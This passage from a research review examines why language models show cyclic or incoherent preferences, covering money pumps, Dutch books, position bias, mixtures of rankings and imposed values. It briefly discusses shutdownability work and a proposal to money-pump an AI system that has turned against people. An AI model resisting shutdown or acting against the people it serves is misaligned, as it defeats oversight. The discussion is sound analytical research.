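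Suppose a model says that a customer would pay up to $400 for flight X and $450 for flight Y. If X costs $300 and Y costs $380, the customer gains $100 from X and $70 from Y. When asked to compare the offers, the model should say that Y must become $30 cheaper to be as good a deal as X. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the customer whichever flight they take.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and compared the average answers. They also checked whether the stated difference between offers A and C equalled the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. The table shows how often the answers disagreed by a statistically significant amount, which would happen about 5% of the time by chance.

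| Model | Direct answer against the route through a third offer | Direct answer against separate prices | Comparisons where the separate prices favour the opposite offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 of 96 | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 of 96 | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 of 96 | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 of 96 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 of 96 | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
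| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 of 96 | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Qwen probably looks the most consistent only because its answers varied more, which makes disagreements harder to detect. The researchers also fitted a set of item values to all of a model's answers about one customer. Even with the best-fitting values, Qwen's typical error for hotels was 45% of the listed price, the largest of the six models. Across all models, the errors were 2 to 6% for flights and apartments and 19 to 45% for hotels. Hotel prices ranged from $100 to $1,000 a night, so the prices in the paired questions may have influenced the answers.

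Significant reversals of preference were much rarer than disagreements about amounts. A test that only counts cycles would therefore miss most of the inconsistencies, but they could still cost money. Suppose that, according to a model's answers, the customer would pay $20 to switch from flight X to Y, $20 to switch from Y to Z, and only $30 to switch from X to Z. These answers rank Z above Y and Y above X, so they contain no cycle. But an agent that trades on them could pay $40 to reach Z in two steps, accept $30 to go back to X, and end up $10 poorer.

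Ford and colleagues made no trades and did not ask people the same questions. What people say they would pay also depends on how they are asked, so the results do not show that the models are less consistent than the customers they represent.

### From inconsistency to a sure profit

Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could exploit a model's cyclic preferences to take money from the person it acts for. The economist Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in 2025 how to construct such schemes. They used models' intransitive preferences to build money pumps and their incoherent probabilities to build Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. They also proposed a way to correct a model's answers after it produces them.

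In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much a bettor could win by betting at the probabilities models state. They gave 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 events the next day. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall, a 38.33% chance to a small rise and an 81.67% chance to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.33%. At those odds, a bettor can buy bets that pay a third of a dollar on each of the first two events, sell a bet that pays the same on the third, and make about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

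The largest guaranteed profit from hypothetical bets against the model averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS 120B and 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. This profit measures how incoherent a model's probabilities are, and a model with perfectly coherent probabilities could still have cyclic preferences among the outcomes.

### A penalty for incoherent choices

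Andrews proposes training models to avoid such inconsistencies. For preferences, the model spends a budget, such as $10 a week, at different prices, and the training penalises contradictions between its purchases.

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What the model buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees and 4 teas | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees and 2 teas | $8 |

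In week 1, the model could have bought the second basket and had $2 left for more coffee or tea, so its choice reveals a preference for the first basket. In week 2, it could have bought the first basket and again had $2 left, so its choice reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that increases with the amount of coffee and tea can explain both purchases.

Contradictions can also run through a chain of purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out both kinds of contradiction. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of them. Unlike the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, Afriat's theorem applies to a finite list of choices, so a researcher can fully check whether its condition holds.

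For training, Andrews needs a measure of how serious a contradiction is. One candidate, the critical cost efficiency index, treats another basket as affordable only if it costs no more than a given share of the budget. The index is the largest share at which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost $8 of the $10 budget, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The index can miss a contradiction if another basket costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that random prices avoid this problem under mild conditions.

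The penalty requires no human labels, since a computer can generate the prices and calculate the score from the model's purchases. Andrews suggests posing the same problem in different words, so that the penalty also covers contradictions caused by wording. A similar penalty for stated probabilities is based on the profit from the best Dutch book, and another applies to investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events.

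Andrews's argument is theoretical, and there may be little for the penalty to correct in simple purchases. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's average consistency index exceeded 0.997 in each of four types of decision, which was higher than people scored in comparable experiments. The study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and Andrews expects harder tests to reveal more violations.

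Andrews also stresses that coherence does not determine which objective a model pursues. A model that spends its whole budget on coffee every week incurs no penalty, even if it is shopping for someone who drinks only tea. Training on the penalty alone could teach a model a simple rule like this, so Andrews intends the penalty to supplement other training signals.

Buchanan and Foster's results show that models with coherent preferences can still differ in what they prefer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored 1.000 on transitivity, monotonicity and continuity, but their estimated risk aversion was 0.007 and 0.004 respectively. The fitted formula predicts that GPT-4o would favour a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation over one with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation, and that GPT-4o mini would favour the second.

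## Where the cycles come from

When a language model answers a forced choice, it reads the whole prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit. A simple rule turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Here u(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the label "A" scores 2, "B" scores 1 and every other token scores far lower, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5.

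Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is equivalent to a random-utility choice. The same probabilities result from adding to each token's score an independent random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution and multiplied by the temperature, and picking the token with the highest total. With only two labels, the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. Economists normally have to infer utilities from choices, but anyone with access to an open model can read these scores directly.

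The model's preferences can still be intransitive. If one prompt lists A, B and C together, their labels receive three scores, which always have an order. But a forced-choice test uses a separate prompt for each pair, and A's score against B can differ from its score against C. For example, A could score 1.0 to B's 0.5 in one prompt, B 1.2 to C's 0.9 in another, and C 0.8 to A's 0.3 in the third. Each answer is a proper random-utility choice, but together they form a cycle.

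Changing the temperature cannot remove such a cycle, because dividing two scores by the same number does not change which is higher. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested 20 open models at ten temperatures, using the gambles from their 2025 study. The number of sets that passed weak stochastic transitivity did not change systematically with temperature. The number that fitted a mixture of rankings rose on average from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30, probably because high temperatures push every choice probability towards 50%, and choices near 50% pass any mixture test.

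A cycle must therefore come from something that shifts the scores from one prompt to the next. The main candidates are the order of the options, a mixture of several rankings, and comparing different pairs on different attributes.

### A cycle caused by option order

Suppose a model scores A, B and C at 0, 4 and 8, so that C is best, and adds 5 to the score of whichever option is listed first. Between two equal options, the extra 5 points give odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of the first, less than the 257 to 1 that Wang and colleagues found for Llama 3.3 70B on work tasks. The table shows which options the model chooses, and how often, when they are listed in alphabetical order and then in reverse.

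| Pair | Alphabetical order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 73% | B, over 99% |
| B and C | B, 73% | C, over 99% |
| A and C | C, 95% | C, over 99% |

When the options are listed in alphabetical order, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, because its push toward the first option is large enough to overcome a gap of 4 but not a gap of 8. In reverse order, the model's choices match its ranking. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders also recovers the ranking.

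Buchanan and Foster measured how often position decides a choice between portfolios. They showed seven open models each pair in both orders and counted the pairs in which the model named the same position twice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal value under the researchers' utility formula.

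The position effect also varies between pairs. Qwen 3 8B slightly favoured the first option in one sample of portfolios and more strongly favoured the second in another. Asking four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing made the effect larger in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds in favour of the first option rose from 1.2:1 to about 14:1. But Wang and colleagues found smaller position effects in models that reason before answering, so asking a model to explain its reasoning may not change its choices in the same way as training it to reason.

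Option order cannot be the only cause, because the 2.3% cycle rate among portfolios remained after Buchanan and Foster corrected for it. Wording matters too. When they rephrased the instructions more neutrally, the share of Gemma 2 9B's chains that closed into a cycle rose from 1.4% to 11.0%. When they put the portfolios in a compact table-like format, the share for Ministral 3 8B rose from 0.6% to 10.7%. The returns and risks were the same in every version.

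### Must a next-word predictor have cycles?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that cycles follow from how these models work. A next-word predictor picks the description of an action that is most likely to follow the prompt, whereas an agent picks the action with the highest expected value. The argument has two main premises. The first, semantic coherence, is that the probability of an answer depends on what the answer says, consistently across prompts. For example, if the model puts 60% of its weight on rankings that place A above B, it must give "A" a probability of 60% when asked to choose between the two. The second, uncertainty, is that the model spreads its weight over several rankings.

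Goldstein's example uses four rankings.

| Ranking, best first | Weight | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | 20% | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| Total weight in favour | | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A model that always gives the most likely answer will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. An agent unsure of its ranking could avoid this cycle by giving each option a utility under each possible ranking, averaging those utilities, and choosing the option with the higher average, because numbers have a consistent order.

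The example works, but spreading a model's weight over enough rankings does not guarantee a cycle, as Goldstein also claims it does. To produce this cycle, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB must together have more than half the weight, because each supports two of the cycle's three choices and every other ranking supports only one. If all ways of dividing the weight among the six rankings were equally likely, a majority cycle would appear one time in 16.

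Some kinds of disagreement never produce a cycle. Suppose a model is unsure how people rank room temperatures of 18, 21 and 24 degrees, but every ranking it considers puts 21 first or second. Its preferences then contain no cycle, however it divides its weight among those rankings. The same holds for any number of temperatures if each ranking has one favourite and places the others lower the further they are from it on either side.

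Goldstein adds that a model that samples its answers can be money-pumped whenever it gives weight to two different rankings. This is false if the rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring options, because every other option then ranks either above both or below both. Many of the cycles that sampling does produce are only noise.

Measured cycle rates are much lower than a guarantee of cycles would suggest. Mazeika and colleagues found rates below 1% for the largest models, the rate in the moral choices was 1.9%, and four of the twelve models that chose portfolios produced no cycles. These rates are compatible with uncertainty over rankings that mostly agree, and also with models scoring each option by something like a formula, as the portfolio results suggest. Goldstein proposes that people could use money pumps to take resources from an AI system that had turned against them,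 but with so few cycles, they would first have to find one in which the model firmly prefers each option to the next.

Actual models also often violate semantic coherence. This premise implies that a model's choice probabilities fit a mixture of rankings, but Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets did. It also implies that swapping the order of two options leaves the answer unchanged, but the answer often changes. Goldstein presents semantic coherence as a requirement of ideal rationality, so these failures do not refute the argument, but they mean the argument may not explain the cycles in today's models. Goldstein accepts that a model could avoid cycles by giving up semantic coherence, for example by deriving its choice between A and C from its answers about the other two pairs, but expects this to make the model worse at predicting text.

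The evidence suggests that the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot matters, although Goldstein considers it irrelevant to the argument. In the 2026 study by Song and colleagues, instruction-tuned models passed the majority-ranking test on an average of 24.4 of 30 sets, compared with 19.9 for base models. On the mixture test, base models passed on more sets, averaging 28.5 compared with 24.9 for instruction-tuned models. Further training may therefore move models from a spread of rankings towards a single one, although base models could also have passed the mixture test simply because their choices were close to even.

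Song and colleagues found that models became less coherent when they could see their earlier choices. The study tested something similar to Goldstein's suggestion that preferences could settle over the course of a conversation, so that each conversation would have its own coherent agent even if the underlying model had none. Before each new choice, 12 models saw a record of their ten most recent ones. The average number of sets with a majority ranking fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and it fell for every model. The number that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7.

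The results also depended on the order of the questions. For Llama 2 13B Base, all 30 sets fitted a mixture in one order and none did in another. Models often failed to repeat a choice even when the same pair came back immediately with its options swapped. For these models, an earlier answer could shift the scores just as other features of the prompt could. Stronger models might make better use of their earlier answers, since the models tested were small and medium-sized open models that answered without reasoning.

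### Several rankings in one model

The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. If equal numbers of voters hold the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the vote. The academic who met students in a different building each day was one person with the same three rankings. Chawla and colleagues propose that language models are similar. Developers train them on text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then on ratings from annotators who may judge the same answers differently. The researchers describe the result as a "parliament of thoughts", in which each answer reflects the combined weight of several coherent perspectives.

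They tested this on seven open models, which compared 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks had correct answers. In these, the model chose the US city with more people or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. In the other two, it chose the funnier joke or the person whom a runaway car should kill. The models judged all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

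The researchers first tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the choices. They ordered the items by average win rate and measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if A beat B 80% of the time and B beat C 70% of the time, A should have beaten C at least 80% of the time, so a rate of 65% was a shortfall of 15 points. They then simulated 1,000 data sets in which one item's chance of beating another rose with the difference between their average win rates and depended on nothing else. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations for nearly every model and task.

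Some of these violations were true cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

P(i over j) = Σ π(k) · [ c(k)/2 + (1 − c(k)) / (1 + exp(−(s(k,i) − s(k,j)))) ]

The sum runs over up to five rankings. Ranking k has weight π(k) and gives option i the score s(k,i). When the model uses ranking k, it decides a share c(k) of comparisons by coin toss. This term allows for replies that describe the choice as random.

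To summarise the weights, the researchers calculated an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)). Two equally weighted rankings count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. They also held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and checked whether the mixture predicted the choices on those pairs better than a single ranking did.

| Task | Effective number of rankings | Models with a value of 1.00 | Improvement on held-out pairs |
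|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.00–4.89 | 1 of 7 | Among the largest |
| Half-lives | 1.00–4.48 | 3 of 7 | Among the largest |
| Jokes | 1.00–3.49 | 2 of 7 | Small or absent |
| City populations | 1.00–4.86 | 2 of 7 | Small or absent |

Holding out whole pairs is a good safeguard, because a more flexible model can always fit the data it has seen. The mixture matched or beat the single ranking in most cases. But the improvement was small or absent for jokes and cities, even though the fit gave about two or more rankings for at least four of the seven models on each task. An effective number of rankings above 1 therefore doesn't establish that a model has several rankings. Values near 5 are hard to interpret because the fit allowed no more than five rankings, and in simulations it recovered five less accurately than four.

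The moral dilemmas support the idea most naturally, because Chawla and colleagues could compare the models with people. Human answers split into three groups. The largest, with 59% of the weight, tended to spare children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, tended to spare doctors, executives and people obeying the law. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, similar to that of the largest human group. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller and older model from the same family, had about two rankings, and neither matched either of these two human groups.

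On factual questions, where a clash of values cannot be the explanation, inconsistent recall of one number can produce the same mathematical pattern as several value systems. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, with weights of 29% and 12%, put it third, close to New York, while the ranking with the most weight put it 41st. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated the strong form, compared with 5.7% overall. Qwen 2.5 14B had a similar problem with Louisville. The researchers call this structured confusion because the errors are concentrated in particular cities.

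### What violations of the strong form leave open

The test compares the data with models in which every option's noise has the same distribution. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, confirms that the standard Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models satisfy the strong form. The unequal-variance version that Mazeika and colleagues used can violate it, as an earlier example showed.

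Suppose a model is comparing city populations, and its best estimates are 1.2 million for city A, 890,000 for city B and 660,000 for city C. Its estimates for A and B are typically off by 10%, but its estimate for C is typically off by a factor of 2.7. If the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, the model picks A over B 98% of the time, B over C 62% of the time and A over C 72% of the time. This is a large violation of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the model to pick A over C at least 98% of the time. Even so, the majority choice in every pair fits the ranking A, B, C.

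Denver could be such a city. If one ranking put it third and another put it 41st, most triples with Denver would violate the strong form, but a single, very uncertain estimate would have the same effect. Chawla and colleagues do not compare their mixture with a model that has one ranking and unequal noise, though they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

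Normal noise cannot explain the cycle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman, even if its variance differs between options, because the option with the higher mean always wins the majority. Other kinds of noise can, as in the case of three dice that each have three equally likely faces: 2, 4 and 9 on die A; 1, 6 and 8 on die B; and 3, 5 and 7 on die C. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times in nine. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) likewise uses dice with very different variances to go beyond models with identical noise. If each option's utility behaved like one of these dice, the majority choices would form a cycle without any clash between perspectives.

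Option order is another problem. Chawla and colleagues repeated their test separately for each version of the instructions and each order, still found significant violations, and concluded that neither wording nor order explains the result. But fixing the order does not remove a push towards the first option. In the earlier example, the cycle appeared when the researcher always listed the options alphabetically. Pooling the two orders does deal with a constant push, and Chawla and colleagues' main test pools them, but it also pools the four versions of the instructions. They describe a test that averages the two orders, but they report controls only for fixed orders.

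The labels may also have contributed. The prompts identified the options by random letters to stop the models from favouring one label. According to the published procedure, however, the researchers drew the two letters once for each pair and reused them in every repetition. If a model tended to choose "A" over "Q", this would shift every answer about that pair in the same direction. Such shifts could produce violations, but they would not improve the predictions of a mixture of rankings for unseen pairs.

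Having several rankings also doesn't explain all the violations. In the eight cases where the effective number of rankings was 1.00, the choices still violated the strong form significantly in the fixed conditions. OLMo 3 7B's answers about half-lives had one of the largest excess shortfalls of any model and task, yet the fit gave only one ranking.

### Why two studies of mixtures seem to disagree

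Chawla and colleagues concluded that a mixture of rankings often explains models' choices better than a single ranking, while Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures rarely fitted. Part of the apparent conflict is terminology, because both groups describe their tests as tests of random utility.

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "random utility" | One score per option, plus independent noise with the same distribution | Any joint distribution of utilities, which amounts to any mixture of rankings |
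| Condition tested | Strong stochastic transitivity | Whether some mixture of rankings gives the exact probabilities |
| Result | Nearly all cases fail | 47 of 60 sets fail |
| Does Condorcet's example pass? | No | Yes |

Chawla and colleagues use "random utility" to mean a single ranking with uniform noise, which they reject in favor of a mixture. Wasson and colleagues use the term more broadly to include mixtures of rankings, and they reject those too. Every version of the formula that Chawla and colleagues fitted is a mixture of rankings in this broader sense, because Bradley-Terry components and coin tosses are both such mixtures. So no choice of weights and scores could reproduce the 47 sets that failed.

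Both results can be correct. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture of rankings predicts choices better than one ranking, and a mixture can do that without fitting the choices exactly. They also pooled eight combinations of instructions and order, and averaging can make choices fit a mixture, as it did for the moral choices. The models also differed, and several that Chawla and colleagues tested reason before answering.

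Option order may explain some of the failures, because Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. In the earlier example, the alphabetical choices give P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) = 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.05 = 1.41, which is above the limit of 1. A model with a single ranking and a strong bias towards the first option can therefore fail the mixture test.

Whether a model's answers fit a mixture can also depend partly on the temperature, which the user controls. In Condorcet's example the same sum is exactly 1. If a model's token probabilities match that example at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature raises each two-thirds majority to 80% and the sum to 1.4. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities at a temperature of 1, so this does not explain their result.

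### Switching between attributes

A chooser can also produce cycles without noise or conflicting rankings. In 1969 Tversky proposed that some people choose between gambles the way the person with the three lottery tickets did, ignoring any difference in the chance of winning that is too small to notice and taking the larger prize. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

The five gambles run from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and each step adds 1/24 to the chance and takes 25 cents off the prize. Someone who ignores only one-step differences in chance picks the first gamble over the second and the second over the third, because the prizes are larger. But they pick the third over the first, because a two-step difference in chance is large enough to count. The rule produces three to five cycles among the ten triples, depending on how many steps the person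 ignores, provided they ignore some differences in chance but not all.

Unlike random noise, this rule predicts the direction of the cycle. In their 2026 study, Song and colleagues therefore counted the cycles in each direction. They tested each of 20 models on a total of 300 triples across all combinations of gamble set and format, and averaged the results over the two orders of each pair. Across all models, 222 cycles ran in Tversky's direction and 108 in the opposite direction. Fourteen models had more cycles in Tversky's direction, five had more in the opposite direction, and one had no cycles.

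If the direction were random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would occur about 6% of the time, even assuming that models from the same family were independent. The evidence for Tversky's direction is therefore suggestive at best, and it depends heavily on a few models. Qwen 3 30B alone accounted for 54 of the 222 cycles, while Llama 3 70B Base had 2 in Tversky's direction and 15 in the other. Neither model size nor instruction tuning had a consistent effect.

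Most models cannot have followed the rule consistently, since that would make 30 to 50% of triples cyclic in the predicted direction. The average was 3.7%, and even Qwen 3 30B reached only 18%. The average choices were also weak, and most models failed to maintain a single ranking at the 75% level. The researchers counted any probability even slightly on the wrong side of 50% as a reversal, which is one reason they found more violations than in their 2025 study. Many of the cycles may therefore be near-ties, perhaps tilted slightly in one direction by how the model weighs chances against prizes.

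A model could also follow the predicted pattern because its training data contain human choices of this kind. But Song and colleagues report much higher rates in models than in people who chose among the same gambles, so simple imitation would not fully explain them.

Cycles among moral wrongs could arise in the same way, if the model judges different pairs by different values. This explanation is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance which value the model will use for each pair.

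### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Cycle rates alone cannot identify a cause, but the explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the test.

| Explanation | Average the log-odds of both orders | Other prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | The cycle disappears | It changes or disappears when the researcher reverses the order of every pair |
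| Several rankings | The cycle remains | The probabilities at a temperature of 1 fit a mixture, and replies that use the same ranking contain no cycle |
| One ranking with unequal normal noise | There is no majority cycle to remove | Violations of the strong form cluster around the options the model is least sure of |
| Switching between attributes | The cycle remains | Its direction follows from the attributes, and it disappears when every difference is large enough to notice |

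Researchers should correct for the order of the options first, because this takes little effort and removes the simplest cause of cycles. Exact token probabilities are better than sampled answers because they contain no sampling noise. Researchers would also have to vary the labels within each pair and keep the wording fixed.

Pairwise choices cannot fully reveal whether a model is using a mixture of rankings. A model that uses one ranking half the time and its exact reverse the other half will split evenly on every pair, just like a model that chooses at random. To tell them apart, researchers need several answers that come from the same ranking, which they could get by asking about all three pairs of a set of three options in a single reply. If the model uses one ranking per reply, no single reply should contain a cycle, even when answers to separate prompts form one. Models that saw their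 past choices became less coherent, so this test could introduce problems of its own, and researchers would have to vary the order of the questions.

Chawla and colleagues suggest checking more directly, by sorting models' written reasoning by topic and by looking for the rankings in the models' internal activations. If replies that mention protecting the vulnerable followed one ranking and replies that mention obeying the law followed another, that would be much stronger evidence for several perspectives than a better statistical fit.

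Denver's win rates against different cities would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model switches between a ranking that puts Denver third and one that puts it 41st, Denver should win about as often against the 10th city as against the 35th. If the model has one uncertain estimate of Denver's rank, Denver should win clearly more often against the 35th. Chawla and colleagues have already collected data on these comparisons.

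Tversky's explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers can redesign the gambles. If a model ignores differences of 1/24 in the chance of winning, widening every gap to 1/4 should remove the cycles, and shrinking every gap should make the model rank the gambles by prize alone. The conflicting-rankings explanation does not predict that cycles will appear and disappear at a particular gap size. A position push would produce a similar pattern, as the example with scores of 0, 4 and 8 showed, so this experiment would also have to correct for order.

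## What cycles predict when a value is imposed

People rarely leave a model to choose purely by its own preferences. They usually impose a value, which is a rule, priority or objective that the model should follow when it chooses. For example, a company forbids its assistant to recommend certain products, a hospital tells a triage system to put safety before speed, and developers train models to favour honest answers. Simple assumptions let us predict how an imposed value would interact with a preference cycle. These predictions are deductions rather than findings, and any of them can fail if a model doesn't meet the assumptions behind it.

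### Forbidding an option

Suppose a landlord asks a model which repair to do first. In direct comparisons, the model picks the roof over the boiler, the boiler over the windows, and the windows over the roof. When asked about all three at once, it picks the roof. The landlord then rules out the boiler because no heating engineer is free. With only the roof and the windows left, the model switches to the windows, even though it had not chosen the option that was removed.

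Some prohibition has this effect whichever repair the model picks from the three:

1. Call the model's choice X. In a three-option cycle, each option loses to exactly one other, so some option Y beats X.
2. Forbid the third option, Z, which the model did not choose.
3. Only X and Y remain, and the model picks Y.

A chooser with a strict ranking cannot switch like this, because it picks the highest-ranked of the three options, and that option stays highest when a lower one is removed.

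The proof assumes that the pairwise preferences are firm, that the model follows them once two options remain, and that the prohibition only removes an option. It makes no assumption about how the model chooses among three. One natural rule is Maximality, which Thornley (2025) uses for larger menus in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. Under Maximality, an agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one. A model following this rule could not choose any of the three options in a cycle, so the model must be using some other rule.

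The most doubtful assumption is that a prohibition only removes an option. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a request to shut down also tells an agent that carrying on could be harmful. If the landlord rules out the boiler because the contractor is unreliable, a coherent model might reconsider the roof. Thorstad also states a more general condition, menu-independence, which requires a preference between two options to hold in every menu that contains both. Some philosophers reject it, and the economist Amartya Sen gave examples of sensible choices that break it. Models can break it too, since adding an inferior portfolio changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. To attribute a switch to a cycle, researchers would therefore have to ask about the three pairs separately and find the cycle there.

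Switches should also be rare. Forbidding the windows instead of the boiler would have left the roof in first place, so only one of the two possible prohibitions changes the choice. In the moral-choice experiment, 1.9% of triples were cycles. At that rate, forbidding one of the two unchosen options at random would change about 1% of choices among three options.

If the cycle comes from a mixture of rankings, the switch appears only in the totals. Suppose the model ranks the repairs roof, boiler, windows 40% of the time; boiler, windows, roof 30% of the time; and windows, roof, boiler 30% of the time. Given all three options, it picks the roof most often, at 40%. Without the boiler, it picks the windows 60% of the time, and the roof's share stays at 40%. If every answer follows one of a fixed mixture of rankings, removing an option can never lower another option's share. Under a firm cycle,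 the roof's share would fall from 100% to zero, so a large fall would count against the mixture explanation.

### Putting one value before everything else

A strict priority sorts options into classes, such as safe and unsafe, and always prefers the higher class. Within a class, the model keeps its original preferences. No cycle can then include both safe and unsafe options, because the model would have to prefer an unsafe option to a safe one somewhere in the cycle. A cycle among three safe options remains, as does one among three unsafe options.

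How many cycles a priority removes depends on how it divides the options. If half the options in a long list are unsafe and cycles are spread evenly across triples, the priority removes about three-quarters of the cycles, because about a quarter of triples fall within one class. If only a tenth of the options are unsafe, it removes about 27%. It would probably remove fewer in practice, because cycles may be most common among options of similar value, which are likely to belong to the same class.

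*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* splits each act into two parts, whether the system shuts down and what else it does. It requires that preferences about either part not depend on preferences about the other. If a chooser meets this condition and has cyclic preferences over ordinary acts, giving strict priority to the shutdown part leaves those cycles in place. Non-Archimedean utilities allow such a priority because no amount of one good has to make up for a loss of another. The continuity axiom of ordinary expected utility rules this out.

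A badly applied priority can even create cycles. Suppose three delivery routes take 60, 50 and 40 minutes and carry accident risks of 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. A model puts safety first but ignores any difference of 1 in 10,000. It picks the 40-minute route over the 50-minute one and the 50-minute route over the 60-minute one, because it treats the routes in each pair as equally safe and chooses the faster one. But it picks the 60-minute route over the 40-minute one, because it doesn't ignore a difference of 2 in 10,000. This is Tversky's rule with safety in place of the chance of winning.

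Comparing the risks exactly would prevent this cycle, but two routes seldom have exactly the same risk, so speed would rarely matter. A fixed cutoff, such as 2.5 in 10,000, avoids both problems. It divides the routes into two classes and cannot create a cycle, though it does not remove a cycle that already exists within a class.

### Adding a weighted value

Many imposed values are considerations for the model to weigh against others. Suppose the value gives each option i a number v(i) and shifts the log-odds of every choice by the difference between the two numbers:

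new log-odds of i over j = old log-odds of i over j + v(i) − v(j)

Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, and positive log-odds mean that i wins more often than j. Around a cycle, the added terms are

(v(A) − v(B)) + (v(B) − v(C)) + (v(C) − v(A)) = 0

so the sum of the three log-odds stays the same, however strong the value is. The table starts with log-odds of 0.6 for each of A over B, B over C and C over A. It then adds values that favour A most and C least.

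| Values added to A, B and C | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum of log-odds | Majority cycle? | Chance of a cycle in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 (65%) | 0.6 (65%) | 0.6 (65%) | 1.8 | Yes | 31% |
| 1, 0.5 and 0 | 1.1 (75%) | 1.1 (75%) | −0.4 (40%) | 1.8 | No | 26% |
| 4, 2 and 0 | 2.6 (93%) | 2.6 (93%) | −3.4 (3%) | 1.8 | No | 3% |

In the second row, the majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but the original inconsistency is still visible in the choice rates. A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, yet A beats C only 60% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model with the same first two rates, A would beat C 90% of the time.

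A falling cycle rate is therefore weak evidence that an imposed value has made a model's preferences more coherent. In the third row, the rate is only 3%, but the log-odds still sum to 1.8. If the three choices are independent, the chance of the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, divided by the chance of its reverse, equals e raised to that sum. The remaining cycles therefore favor the first direction by e^1.8, or about 6 to 1, as they do in every other row.

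Imposing a value can also make a majority cycle appear. If a model starts with the second row's choices and someone imposes values of 0, 0.5 and 1, its log-odds return to 0.6 each, which produces a cycle. This should happen mainly when the imposed value roughly cancels the model's own ranking. Telling a model to favour the options it normally likes least could therefore reveal inconsistencies that don't show in its ordinary choices.

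This assumes that the model keeps its old log-odds and adds the new value to them. A model might instead give its old preferences less weight. If it halved them before adding the value, the sum around the cycle would also halve. It might also judge the new value inconsistently, for example by finding A safer than B, B safer than C and C safer than A, and the added terms would no longer cancel.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

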